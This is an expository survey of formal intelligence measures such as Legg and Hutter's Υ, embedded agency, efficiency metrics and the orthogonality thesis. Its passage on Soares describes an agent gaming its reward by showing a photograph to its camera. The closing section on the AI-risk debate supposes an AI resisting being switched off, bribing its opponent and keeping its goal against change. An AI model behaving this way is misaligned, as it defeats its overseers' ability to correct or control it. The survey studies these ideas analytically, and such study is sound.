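The measure of anticipation is only a rough guide to whether agents model one another. In a competition, it uses whichever available opponent gives the agent the greatest advantage over a random one. In matching pennies, a predictor that always plays heads anticipates nothing, yet it gets the highest possible value if the opponents include an evader that also always plays heads. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo admit that the idea is hard to formalise and call their definition an approximation.

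Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, concentrate on the practical requirements. Rewards and total weights must be bounded, as they are in Υ. Ideally the slots are symmetric, so that testing an agent in one slot is enough. They measure a test's error by the average squared difference between its result and the true score, which equals the square of its bias plus its variance. For example, a test whose results average 0.1 too high, with a variance of 0.03, has an error of 0.04. Running more exercises lowers the variance but takes longer, and it can't correct the bias.

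Validity is harder to achieve. The environments and companions must be varied enough that no ready-made strategy succeeds everywhere, but they should also require as little as possible beyond social ability. These aims conflict because more varied environments usually require more kinds of skill. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo give no formula for validity because it depends on whether the definition matches an informal idea of social ability.

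### What happened when agents shared an environment

Before setting out these requirements, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried adding agents to the environments of the anytime test. They used spaces with nine cells, where Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones. Their six agents were Q-learning, its relatives SARSA and QV-learning, a random agent, the follower that chases Good, and the agent with foresight, now called the "oracle".

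In the competitive version, agents in the same cell split that cell's reward. In the cooperative version, every agent received the average of all agents' rewards. Each experiment used 100 environments.

| Agents present | Rewards | Result for the learners |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Individual | Approached the follower's score of just over 0.5 after 10,000 steps |
| All six | Competitive | About as bad as the random agent |
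| Three learners and the random agent | Competitive | Below 0.02 after 10,000 steps |
| Three learners | Competitive | Q-learning and SARSA near 0.2, QV-learning about 0.1, after 100,000 steps |
| Three learners | Cooperative | Slightly better overall, with SARSA gaining the most |
| Two Q-learners against two SARSA agents | Teams | No significant difference between the teams |

The learners did badly because they keep a table with an entry for every situation. With nine cells, each additional agent can multiply the number of situations by nine, so two companions can make the table 81 times as large, and five can make it 59,049 times as large. The follower and the oracle, which have no such table, still did well in competition.

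When rewards were shared, a learner also couldn't tell whether its own action or another agent's had earned the reward. The learners did worse under cooperation than under competition when the random agent was present.

Within each team, one member averaged about 0.13 and the other close to zero. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues labelled the members "best" and "worst" after seeing their results, so some gap would appear even if chance alone decided which member did better. The gap does not by itself show that the members took different roles. *On Measuring Social Intelligence* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) reports a version of the study without the follower and the oracle.

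The researchers find the results somewhat encouraging for the Darwin–Wallace distribution, since adding even unintelligent agents made the environments much harder in a single step. They guess that people would still cope, so a test with several agents might reveal the gap between people and Q-learning that the earlier experiment did not detect. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The results also don't show that the harder environments measured social intelligence. A random agent has no intentions to infer, and a few objects moving at random would have enlarged the tables just as much.

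### When do groups do better than individuals?

In *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016) measured groups instead of individuals. In their experiments, agents usually did better in a group than alone. They also used Good and Evil, but on a grid whose opposite edges join. An agent earned 1 for sharing Good's cell and 1/2 for being next to it, and lost the same amounts for Evil. Agents didn't use up these rewards, so they never had to compete for them.

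Most of the groups consisted of simple "local search" agents, which see only the neighbouring cells and move to the one with the highest reward. They cooperated in one of four ways:

- Leaving marks: agents add false rewards to nearby cells to attract others.
- Auction: the agent that sees the highest reward chooses where everyone goes.
- Pooling: all agents share what they see.
- Imitation: agents follow an oracle that knows Good's future moves, whenever it is nearby.

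Q-learning and SARSA agents cooperated by filling in one shared table. Each score is the average reward per agent per step over 1,000 runs of 50 steps, with groups of ten agents. Chmait and colleagues measure a grid's uncertainty as the logarithm of the number of possible positions for Good and Evil, so their values of 13.2 and 19.6 bits correspond to grids of about 100 and 900 cells.

| Agents | Score at 13.2 bits | Score at 19.6 bits |
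|---|---|---|
| Local search, alone | 0.337 | 0.042 |
| Local search, leaving marks | 0.403 | 0.058 |
| Local search, auction | 0.374 | 0.144 |
| Local search, pooling | 0.383 | 0.211 |
| Local search, imitation | 0.573 | 0.073 |
| Q-learning, alone | 0.252 | 0.021 |
| Q-learning, shared table | 0.403 | 0.031 |
| SARSA, alone | 0.271 | 0.023 |
| SARSA, shared table | 0.451 | 0.035 |
| Oracle, alone | 0.821 | 0.706 |

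On the small grid, the local search agents did best by imitating an expert. On the large grid, they rarely met the expert, and pooling raised their score to five times that of a lone agent. So the ranking of these groups depends on the size of the test world.

Which method does better also depends on the number of agents and the length of the test. At 17.8 bits, imitation beat the auction in groups of five, but the auction did better in groups of ten or more. Groups grew to as many as 70 agents, with most of the improvement coming from the first few added. At 17.2 bits, the auction led for about 300 steps before imitation overtook it.

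Chmait and colleagues also varied which agents could communicate with each other. Groups in which all agents shared information with each other did best, but this requires n(n − 1)/2 connections for n agents, or 2,415 for 70. Large groups divided into four subgroups performed almost as well with far fewer connections. When a single agent controlled all the others and ignored what they saw, the group did no better on average than agents working alone.

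The last experiment separated finding Good from predicting its movements. All agents started next to Good, which followed patterns of low, medium or high complexity. Scores fell as the patterns became more complex, and groups of local search agents no longer did better than lone ones. Their earlier advantage apparently came from searching more of the grid at once, which requires sharing information but no understanding of the other agents. Groups of learners kept an advantage, and complexity lowered their scores less. This may partly reflect extra practice, since ten agents filling in one table gather ten times as much experience in the same number of training rounds.

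## What does the measure miss by placing the agent outside its environment?

In the formula Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), the agent π and the environment μ are separate rules that exchange only actions, observations and rewards. The tested agent stays outside the environment even in the social tests, where other agents are part of it. Nothing in μ can change π, and μ does not change while π chooses an action, so the time π takes does not affect its score.

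Critics call this picture dualist, after René Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. A real machine is an embedded agent, because it runs inside the world it acts in, and that world can change or destroy it.

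### A falling anvil and a hot processor

Suppose a robot can drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. Υ can represent a fatal blow with an environment that stops giving rewards after that action. A blow that wipes out only half the robot's memories is harder to represent. The rule π covers every possible history, so by definition the robot still remembers everything and chooses as well as before. A designer could write an environment that replaces the robot's later actions with those of a damaged copy, but that environment would impose the same copy's choices on every other agent. Each agent should instead suffer damage to its own memory, which an environment in Υ can't inflict because it receives the agent's actions but has no access to the agent's rule.

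Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives an example in which thinking itself has consequences. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and can either take one or crack a code and take all ten. Cracking the code requires so much computation that it may heat up the agent's processor. If the box's thermometer detects too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the agent gets 0, whatever it does. Two agents might send the same correct code, one after a fast search that overheats its processor and the other after a slower calculation that doesn't. Under Υ, both must score 10, because μ receives the code but not the heat.

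Soares also shows why an agent can't fix this by considering only small worlds. Suppose a predictor considers every short program that takes at most a million steps per turn. Running them all takes more than a million steps per turn, so the world that runs the predictor must take more than a million too. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to the world it lives in.

### An agent that its environment computes

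Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removes the separation between agent and environment in stages. It starts with Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", in which the goal is to find the best program for a particular machine. The program gets a fixed time per turn, such as 0.01 seconds, and the machine takes a default action if the program hasn't chosen one by then. In the next stage, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code and memory. In the last, the environment also does the agent's computing, so no outside machine remains.

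In the final version, programmers place an initial program π₁ of at most l bits in the environment. The environment then follows its own laws, and π₂, π₃ and so on are the later states of the part where the program began. The program's score is its expected utility:

V(π₁) = expected value of Σ γₜ u(π₁, …, πₜ)

The expectation uses ρ, a probability distribution over what the environment does next. The utility function u gives every history a value between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ add up to 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. The formula has no actions, observations or time limit, because these are now events in the environment. It still needs the length limit l, because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits programmers are prepared to write. The program can grow beyond that length once it is running.

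Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, some of which form its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart pattern survives and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The agent may have to detect and avoid gliders. As it does so, the heart may drift away from its original cells, and the agent may mix with its surroundings until it has no clear boundary. The score doesn't require one, because u can depend on any part of the grid or all of it.

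Υ measures success only by the rewards an agent receives. Soares imagines an agent that is rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces, so it puts a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens. Orseau and Ring's utility function can depend on the real faces instead, but somebody has to define a face in terms of the environment's states. Soares finds this difficult even for something as well defined as diamond, because the agent's best model of physics may not contain atoms in any obvious form.

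The new score covers both the anvil and the heat, but it gives up much of what made Υ a measure of general ability. In the Game of Life, a block of four live cells never changes unless something hits it. If the heart were such a block and gliders were rare, a square that did nothing would score almost as high as the one best at avoiding them. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Soares objects that the definition doesn't explain how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent, because someone must supply ρ, which already contains our beliefs about the world. Orseau and Ring themselves acknowledge that we know far too little about ρ.

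The choice of reference machine also matters more here than in Υ. Orseau and Ring point out that an environment that can read code can give one particular agent 0 forever and every other agent 1. A reference machine can therefore rank two agents differently just because their code differs, whereas in Υ it can do so only if they act differently.

An embedded agent that thinks about its own future faces a further difficulty, because its later self is part of the world it has to predict. *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a model by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that uses formal logic. In it, a naively designed agent can put off an important task forever, because it can always conclude that a later version of itself will do it. Orseau and Ring avoid the issue by ranking programs only on their results, whether or not they reason about themselves.

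### What should I program into my robot?

A LessWrong author with the username Squark tried to fill the gap that Orseau and Ring had left at ρ. Squark (2014), in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, starts from a tentative model of the hardware that will run the agent. Each hypothesis about the universe gets a simplicity weight, which is lower if the hardware model soon fails in that universe:

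weight = 2^(−length) × (1 − e^(−s/t))

Here s is the number of steps for which the hypothesis agrees with the hardware model, and t is roughly how long the programmer expects the model to hold. With t = 1,000, a hypothesis in which the hardware always works as expected keeps its full weight, but one in which the hardware fails after ten steps keeps 1%. The agent can therefore rely on its own circuits at first without being certain of them.

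The score is the value of a decision about what to program into the robot. Squark evaluates this decision with updateless decision theory (UDT), which judges a choice by what follows logically if the decision procedure makes it. Simply averaging over the universes in which a program occurs could favor a useless program that happens to occur mostly in fortunate universes. The program runs inside the universe, so its running time and side effects count toward the score. For the same reason, Squark can't give a simple description of the best program, whereas Hutter could give one for Υ with AIXI.

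Squark soon listed several problems in *Followup to* (2014), including the difficulty of knowing what t should be. An agent that discovers even a small, early error in its hardware model loses all grounds for trusting its own mind. For example, the model might describe a human brain down to its particles, when the brain is really a computer simulation that goes no deeper than molecules. The brain might work well, but it would no longer have a reason to believe its own conclusions.

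The revised version drops t and uses two universes. In the ideal universe, the hardware never breaks, but utility depends on the physical universe, where a falling anvil can break it. The two are linked only by logic, in that what the program would do in the ideal universe is evidence about what imperfect copies of it do in the physical one. The utility function must now apply to every possible universe, including those that contain nothing like what the programmer cares about.

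One reader objected that the first version didn't help an agent trust its own reasoning, and Squark agreed that the problem returned in the choice of a logical system, since such a system can't prove its own soundness. Another reader, whose work Squark had cited, couldn't follow most of the second version because of its notation. Squark didn't calculate a score for any actual device in either post, so it is hard to tell whether the ranking would be sensible.

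### Which failures have proofs?

Wyeth and Hutter found that the common claim that AIXI would fail as an embedded agent is usually made without proof. They examine the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. The original AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts only observations and rewards. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, so it expects the same laws to explain all three.

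Joint AIXI's mixture may contain no hypothesis that describes its own behaviour, because it includes only hypotheses that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI is harder to compute than that. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their very simple test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule. The original AIXI's predictor learns it whatever the actions are.

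A small change to the predictor removes this failure. Solomonoff's mixture assigns some probability to the sequence stopping. The corrected predictor drops this probability and rescales the others to sum to 1. For example, if the mixture gives 0.6 to a 1, 0.2 to a 0 and 0.2 to stopping, the first two become 0.75 and 0.25. The probability given to the right observation and reward then approaches 1 in every deterministic environment in the class, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

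The harmful sequence of actions in the negative theorem is uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose it, so the theorem doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly. The theorem is also about prediction, and doesn't cover anvils, overheating or other physical damage. Wyeth and Hutter prefer another variant, reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can include agents like itself. It relies on a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. Reflective AIXI's main limitation, which they consider serious, is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

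### When a choice is evidence about others

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on reflective oracles to design agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. These agents predict their own actions, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Suppose each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent believes that the other copy will make the same choice with probability p, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7 (about 71%). In Υ, the other copy would be part of μ, a program that stays the same whichever agent the examiner tests, so defecting in a single round would always earn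 1 or 2 points more.

The simplicity weighting gives these agents a reason to expect such similarities. A universe's description needs about 2,000 bits to specify two different agents with 1,000-bit programs, but little more than 1,000 to specify two copies of the same agent. The theory also guarantees that the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, so their predictions of one another converge to the truth. But it doesn't provide a new score, and it describes ideal agents that start from Solomonoff's uncomputable prior, so it doesn't address the limits on a real agent's computation.

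### Should intelligence include making do with less?

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence around this limit, as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) says that Wang's program NARS applies this idea by reasoning from incomplete, uncertain evidence and revising its beliefs as more evidence arrives.

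Legg and Hutter consider a condition about limited resources either superfluous or wrong. If such limits are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition of intelligence needn't mention them. If they are avoidable, perhaps because someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter make the same point with the example of a small-brained rat that has human-level ability. They call the amount of intelligence per unit of computation the "efficiency of intelligence", and regard it as a key goal of AI research but not as part of the definition. Using data efficiently does raise an agent's score on Υ, since an agent that learns from fewer observations can start collecting rewards sooner. François Chollet's later measure also concerns efficient learning.

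The rat is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but Wang's definition doesn't require that. A rat that adapted as well as a human would also satisfy his definition, and he needn't call it more intelligent than the human. The disagreement is about AIXI, which has the highest possible Υ but falls outside Wang's definition because it never lacks resources.

The first half of Legg and Hutter's reply is also weaker than it looks, because a real limit affects a score only if the formula includes it. Υ leaves out computation time, since the environment always waits for the agent to act. Orseau and Ring point out that a real machine built to AIXI's specification would compute forever and never act. Russell's time slices would correct this, but the score would then belong to a program on a particular machine, and the same program might score higher on a faster processor.

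### Dividing power by performance

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, proposes a measure of efficiency that leaves the definition of intelligence alone. He replaces Υ's infinite sum with a weighted score I on a finite list of tasks, then divides the system's power consumption P by it:

Φ = P / I

If a system scores 0.8 and uses 20 watts, its Φ is 25 watts per unit of intelligence. A system with the same score that uses 2,000 watts has a Φ of 2,500. Lower is better, so Legg and Hutter's rat would have a better Φ than a human and the same I.

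Perrier also derives a minimum for Φ from Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing a bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat. At room temperature, erasing a billion billion bits per second takes at least 0.003 watts. He assumes that a system's score can't exceed some constant α times the number of irreversible operations it performs, because planning merges possible futures and overwrites memories, which destroys information. Designers can therefore lower the minimum by wasting less energy in the hardware or by finding algorithms that achieve more with each irreversible step.

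The bound depends entirely on this assumption, and Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the assumption holds. Without a value for α, the bound doesn't give a figure in watts. The ratio also favours weak systems that use very little power. A chip that scores 0.01 on a thousandth of a watt has a Φ of 0.1, which is 250 times that of the 20-watt system, though the chip can do almost nothing. Φ is therefore useful for comparing systems of similar ability, such as one algorithm on different processors, but it can't replace I.

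### Does a program have a score without a body?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the split between software and hardware repeats Descartes's mistake of separating mind from body. He writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware or interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the world, which determines whether that behaviour succeeds. Replacing f₂ or f₃ can change the result even if f₁ stays the same, so he concludes that a claim about the software alone is meaningless. He supports this with Leike and Hutter's finding that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only on its own reference machine.

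This objection is sound against scoring a program file, but it is less damaging to Υ, which scores a policy. A policy is already behaviour, so it corresponds to f₂(f₁). Υ depends on an interpreter mainly through the environments' weights, which is the reference machine problem again.

Bennett instead treats mind, body and surroundings as one system. He starts with a set of possible states of the world and represents each statement by the set of states in which it is true. A body makes available a finite vocabulary of these statements, and a task specifies which outputs are correct for which inputs. The system should learn the "weakest" correct policy, the one that rules out the least. Suppose it has seen that 1 should give 2 and 3 should give 6. "Double the number" and "answer 2 to 1, answer 6 to 3, and accept no other input" both fit, but the first is weaker because it also allows answers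 to other inputs. Bennett proves that weaker policies are more likely to carry over to new tasks if all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely.

Bennett defends equal likelihood by arguing that the environment does not favor any goal. But the result holds only for a fixed vocabulary, so the choice of body now matters much as the choice of reference machine did. In his 2025 survey, he calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as a submarine and a delivery robot, each of which can do things the other cannot.

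### Letting the environment consult the agent

Samuel Alexander and his colleagues proposed a change to Υ that uses "extended environments", which can run a copy of the agent and base rewards on what it would do in situations that never occur. One such environment rewards the agent only if it acts as it would have acted had all its earlier rewards been zero. An ordinary environment can't do this, because two agents that have behaved identically so far may still differ in what they would have done with different rewards. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on its own behaviour to do well across many extended environments.

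The examiner must be able to copy the agent and restart it at will, which excludes people and animals. This also excludes AIXI, since no computer can run a copy of it. But an extended environment can represent the robot that loses half its memories. After the anvil falls, the environment can run the copy on only the remaining memories and use the copy's action in place of the robot's own. An extended environment still can't represent Soares's box of prizes, because the copy's actions don't show how hot the processor became.

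## Does the measure show that capability is separate from values?

The formula for Υ doesn't mention any particular goal, such as winning at chess or feeding the hungry. This seems to support the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the thesis as a claim that, among all possible agents, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He imagines machines, some superintelligent, whose only final goal is to make paperclips or count the grains of sand on an island.

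In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong grants that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can hardly act. He defends a narrower version, that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided the goals aren't too complex and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Both versions concern what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal might still be difficult in practice.

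### From a formula to real machines

Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Υ names no particular goal, because it averages over environments that reward different things.
- A planning algorithm can take its goal as an input.
- Real systems of any capability can have any goal.

AIXI is an example of a planner that takes its goal as an input. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* presents it as a special case of a more general agent that maximises a utility function. The agent becomes AIXI if the utility of a history is the latest reward in that history. A programmer could substitute a different function, such as the number of paperclips the agent has observed, without changing the rest of the algorithm.

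The measure doesn't show that real systems can combine any capability with any goal, just as a temperature scale that applies to all substances doesn't show that every substance can reach every temperature. AIXI shows only that one design, with unlimited computation, can be given any computable goal. Armstrong points out that many other designs, including neural networks and humans, have no separate utility function that a programmer could replace.

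An argument from AIXI to real machines therefore needs further premises, including that a reward signal can express the goal in question. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) discusses a theorem about a standard type of reward function, which depends only on the current situation and action. Such a function can represent someone's preferences among policies only if those preferences satisfy five conditions. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which require consistency in choices between gambles, and the fifth concerns timing. For example, a parent with one toy and two children might prefer tossing a coin to giving the toy directly to either child. This preference breaks one of the four axioms, so no such reward function can express it unless the outcomes also record how the parent decided.

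Another premise is that a machine with limited resources can pursue the goal well. Armstrong imagines asking a being like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G, to design an agent that could exist in our world and would achieve G. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that, for some goal, this being would fail, and a human society would fail too, even if it tried for a million years. That seems implausible for most goals, but the thought experiment shows only that the being would design the best possible agent for G. That agent might not be highly intelligent.

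The last premise is that the process that makes a machine capable can also give it the goal and leave that goal in place. Armstrong's best argument for this uses an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a certain action. Someone with an oracle could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. This AI would ask the oracle about each available action and choose the one that best served G, so the pair would act as a superintelligence with that goal. The argument works if developers can build an oracle whose answers don't depend on goals of its own. Armstrong says his results make the thesis more likely for machines people could build, but don't prove it.

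Even a proof of the orthogonality thesis would not show which goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that knowing a combination of intelligence and goals is possible tells us almost nothing about how often it will occur. For example, most developers don't want to build a machine that is hostile to people, and a machine may be unable to model social behaviour without acquiring some sense of social responsibility. The post also argues that the thesis's name is misleading, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which is a much stronger claim than the one Bostrom and Armstrong defend.

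A trained system, such as a current language model, can be very different from a planner with a replaceable goal. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a procedure for finding the least demanding intervention that shifts each of ten values in a model, such as security or benevolence. If none of the less demanding interventions shifts a value past a set threshold, the procedure classes that value as locked in by pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Most of the models also became less sensitive to their surroundings when they reasoned step by step before answering. Reasoning and values therefore interact in these systems, but better reasoning doesn't necessarily produce better values, and retraining might still give an equally capable model different ones.

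### An agent that doesn't want the reward

Υ isn't neutral between goals. Its environments reward different things, but an agent always scores by collecting the reward. A highly capable agent that cares only about paperclips might do no better than a random agent in environments where paperclips bring no reward, and a version of AIXI that minimises reward gets the lowest possible score despite its ability.

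An examiner could try to attribute to each agent an internal reward that reflects what it actually wants. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers one version, in which the internal reward is avoiding surprise, and objects that nobody can test such rewards. These rewards can explain what an agent did, but they don't provide a direct measurement.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) keeps the external reward but allows it to be negative. Each reward lies between −1 and 1, as does an agent's expected total reward in any environment. Every agent π then has a dual, which acts as π would if the sign of every reward were reversed. Every environment also has a dual, which gives −r wherever the original gives r.

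Suppose an environment lasts two rounds. Going up earns 0.1 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, and going down loses the same amounts. A simple learner starts by going up, repeats the action if the result was positive, and switches if it was negative. Here are its total rewards, along with those of its dual and of an agent that always goes up:

| Agent | Original environment | Dual environment | Sum |
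|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Learner's dual | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Always up | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

In the original environment, the learner's dual goes up, treats the reward of 0.1 as a punishment, switches to down and loses 0.5. If the two environments have equal weight, the learner and its dual get exactly opposite scores, and the agent that ignores rewards gets zero.

Alexander and Hutter prove that the same holds for the whole measure if the reference machine gives every environment the same complexity as its dual:

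Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π)

They also show how to convert any reference machine into one that meets this condition. Each program on the new machine starts with an extra bit that indicates whether to reverse the signs of the rewards, much as in the AIQ test. In the symmetric measure, every agent that ignores rewards scores zero.

Alexander and Hutter propose symmetry as a desirable property for a reference machine, but it only partly solves the problem of biased machines. If an agent's first action leads to heaven in one environment, the same action leads to hell in the dual, where rewards are negated, so the two scores cancel out. But if the original environment gives a tiny reward before the first action, the dual gives a tiny punishment. An agent can then tell the two apart and might choose correctly in both or wrongly in both, so the scores need not cancel. If a machine gave this pair most of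 the weight, the agent's score would still depend mostly on its first action in each.

Alexander and Hutter's measure could also ignore the sign of the score. A student who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows the material as well as one who answers every question right. By the same reasoning, an agent with a score of −0.9 may be as intelligent as one with 0.9 but want the opposite. Alexander and Hutter note that ignoring the sign would fit the orthogonality thesis better. They consider both versions valid, with the signed score measuring performance and the absolute value measuring the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme.

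Ignoring the sign accommodates only one additional goal, the opposite of the original. The paperclip maximiser that ignores rewards still gets zero, the same as a machine that always repeats one action. Alexander and Hutter describe an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each environment and acts as π or its dual throughout. Even if π is AIXI, so that the agent always pursues either reward or punishment with the greatest possible skill, its successes and failures cancel and it scores zero.

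### Judging agents by their own goals

A more direct approach is to ask how well an agent gets what it wants. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and counts how many are at least as good as the one it achieved:

power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good)

Suppose a robot can set ten on/off switches, which gives 1,024 possible settings. If it reaches its favourite setting, it has shown 10 bits of optimisation power, because 1,024 is 2^10. If it reaches its fourth choice, it has shown 8 bits, because the top four settings are 1/256 of the total and 256 is 2^8. A second robot with the opposite preferences also gets 10 bits for reaching its own favourite, so neither goal has an advantage.

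The main difficulty is that the examiner has to know the agent's preferences. Any series of 30 coin tosses would count as 30 bits of success for a mind that wanted exactly that series. Yudkowsky answers that one should assume a mind with preferences only if this shortens the total description of what happened. Describing a wish for one random series takes about as many bits as describing the series itself, so assuming the wish doesn't make the description shorter. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, another forum post, suggests averaging over all utility functions when the agent's own is unknown, with more weight for simpler ones. But if each function and its opposite have equal weight, and the agent doesn't know which one applies, its gains under one would cancel its losses under the other, and every agent would score zero.

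Counting outcomes also requires deciding how likely each one was to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from a default, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. If the switches would have ended up in the robot's preferred setting half the time anyway, reaching it counts as only 1 bit. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* adds that when an agent acts over time, someone has to choose how to combine its results at different moments.

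Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that rich or powerful people can also bring about unlikely outcomes, and that the measure ignores the number of attempts. A robot that tries all 1,024 settings until it finds its favourite gets the same 10 bits as one that works out the answer. Yudkowsky doesn't equate the measure with intelligence. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and the formula measures neither efficiency nor the range of domains.

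The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy deals with unknown goals by looking for one that explains complicated behaviour briefly. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some utility function U and some beliefs ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ) + g

K(U) is the number of bits needed to describe the goal, and D(ζ) is the number of bits by which the beliefs depart from Solomonoff's universal mixture. Suppose the goal takes 100 bits and the beliefs take 50. If every policy that does equally well needs a program of at least 1,150 bits, g is at least 1,000. The score stays near zero for a rock that is assigned the goal of doing exactly what it does, or a random policy that is assigned the goal of following its own long list of moves, because describing such a goal takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour.

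Kosoy's measure depends much less on the reference machine than Υ does, because changing the machine can shift g by at most a fixed number of bits. This shift can still reorder agents with modest scores. Calculating g is a worse problem, since it requires searching through every goal, every set of beliefs and every rival policy. It is also unclear whether highly intelligent behaviour always points to one well-defined goal. Kosoy conjectured that it does, but later came to think the formal version of the conjecture was false.

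Empowerment is defined without reference to goals. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can send to its later observations. If each action has only one possible result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach any of eight distinguishable cells in two moves has 3 bits of empowerment, and one in a corner that can reach only four has 2 bits. Empowerment depends more on the agent's position than on its ability, so a skilled agent in a locked room has less of it than an unskilled agent in an open field. An examiner could instead score agents on how well they increase their empowerment, but an agent that gave up some of its options to achieve a goal would then lose points.

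In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) derives a reward from the environment itself, so nobody has to supply one. The reward depends on how much of some resource, such as actions, running time or energy, it takes to bring about a change. McCane measures an agent's competence by comparing its performance with the best possible, and separately measures how quickly its competence improves with experience.

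The choice of resource determines what counts as an achievement. Walking 1,000 steps down a corridor takes many actions but only a short program, while entering a random 20-digit code takes few actions but a longer program. McCane shows that a computer can calculate the action-based version of the measure in a reasonable time, but that the version based on program length is uncomputable without outside help. Although nobody has to invent the reward, an agent that pursues something else will still get a low score.

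### Do warnings about AI use two meanings of intelligence?

Υ also comes up in a dispute about whether AI could destroy humanity. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) reconstruct the usual argument from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, for which they quote Legg and Hutter's definition.

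The difference matters because people can reconsider their goals. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine with general intelligence should also be able to reconsider its goals. A machine that can't, such as AlphaGo, has no information about anything beyond its board and is no threat to humanity. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. They ask why a machine that can think this broadly would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

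Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could consider whether some other goal is better than winning at Go, but it would judge that by its current standard, which is how many games it wins. Changing the goal would usually mean fewer wins, so it would keep the goal. There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and all the paperclips it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems instead. The maximiser accepts because that leads to more paperclips.

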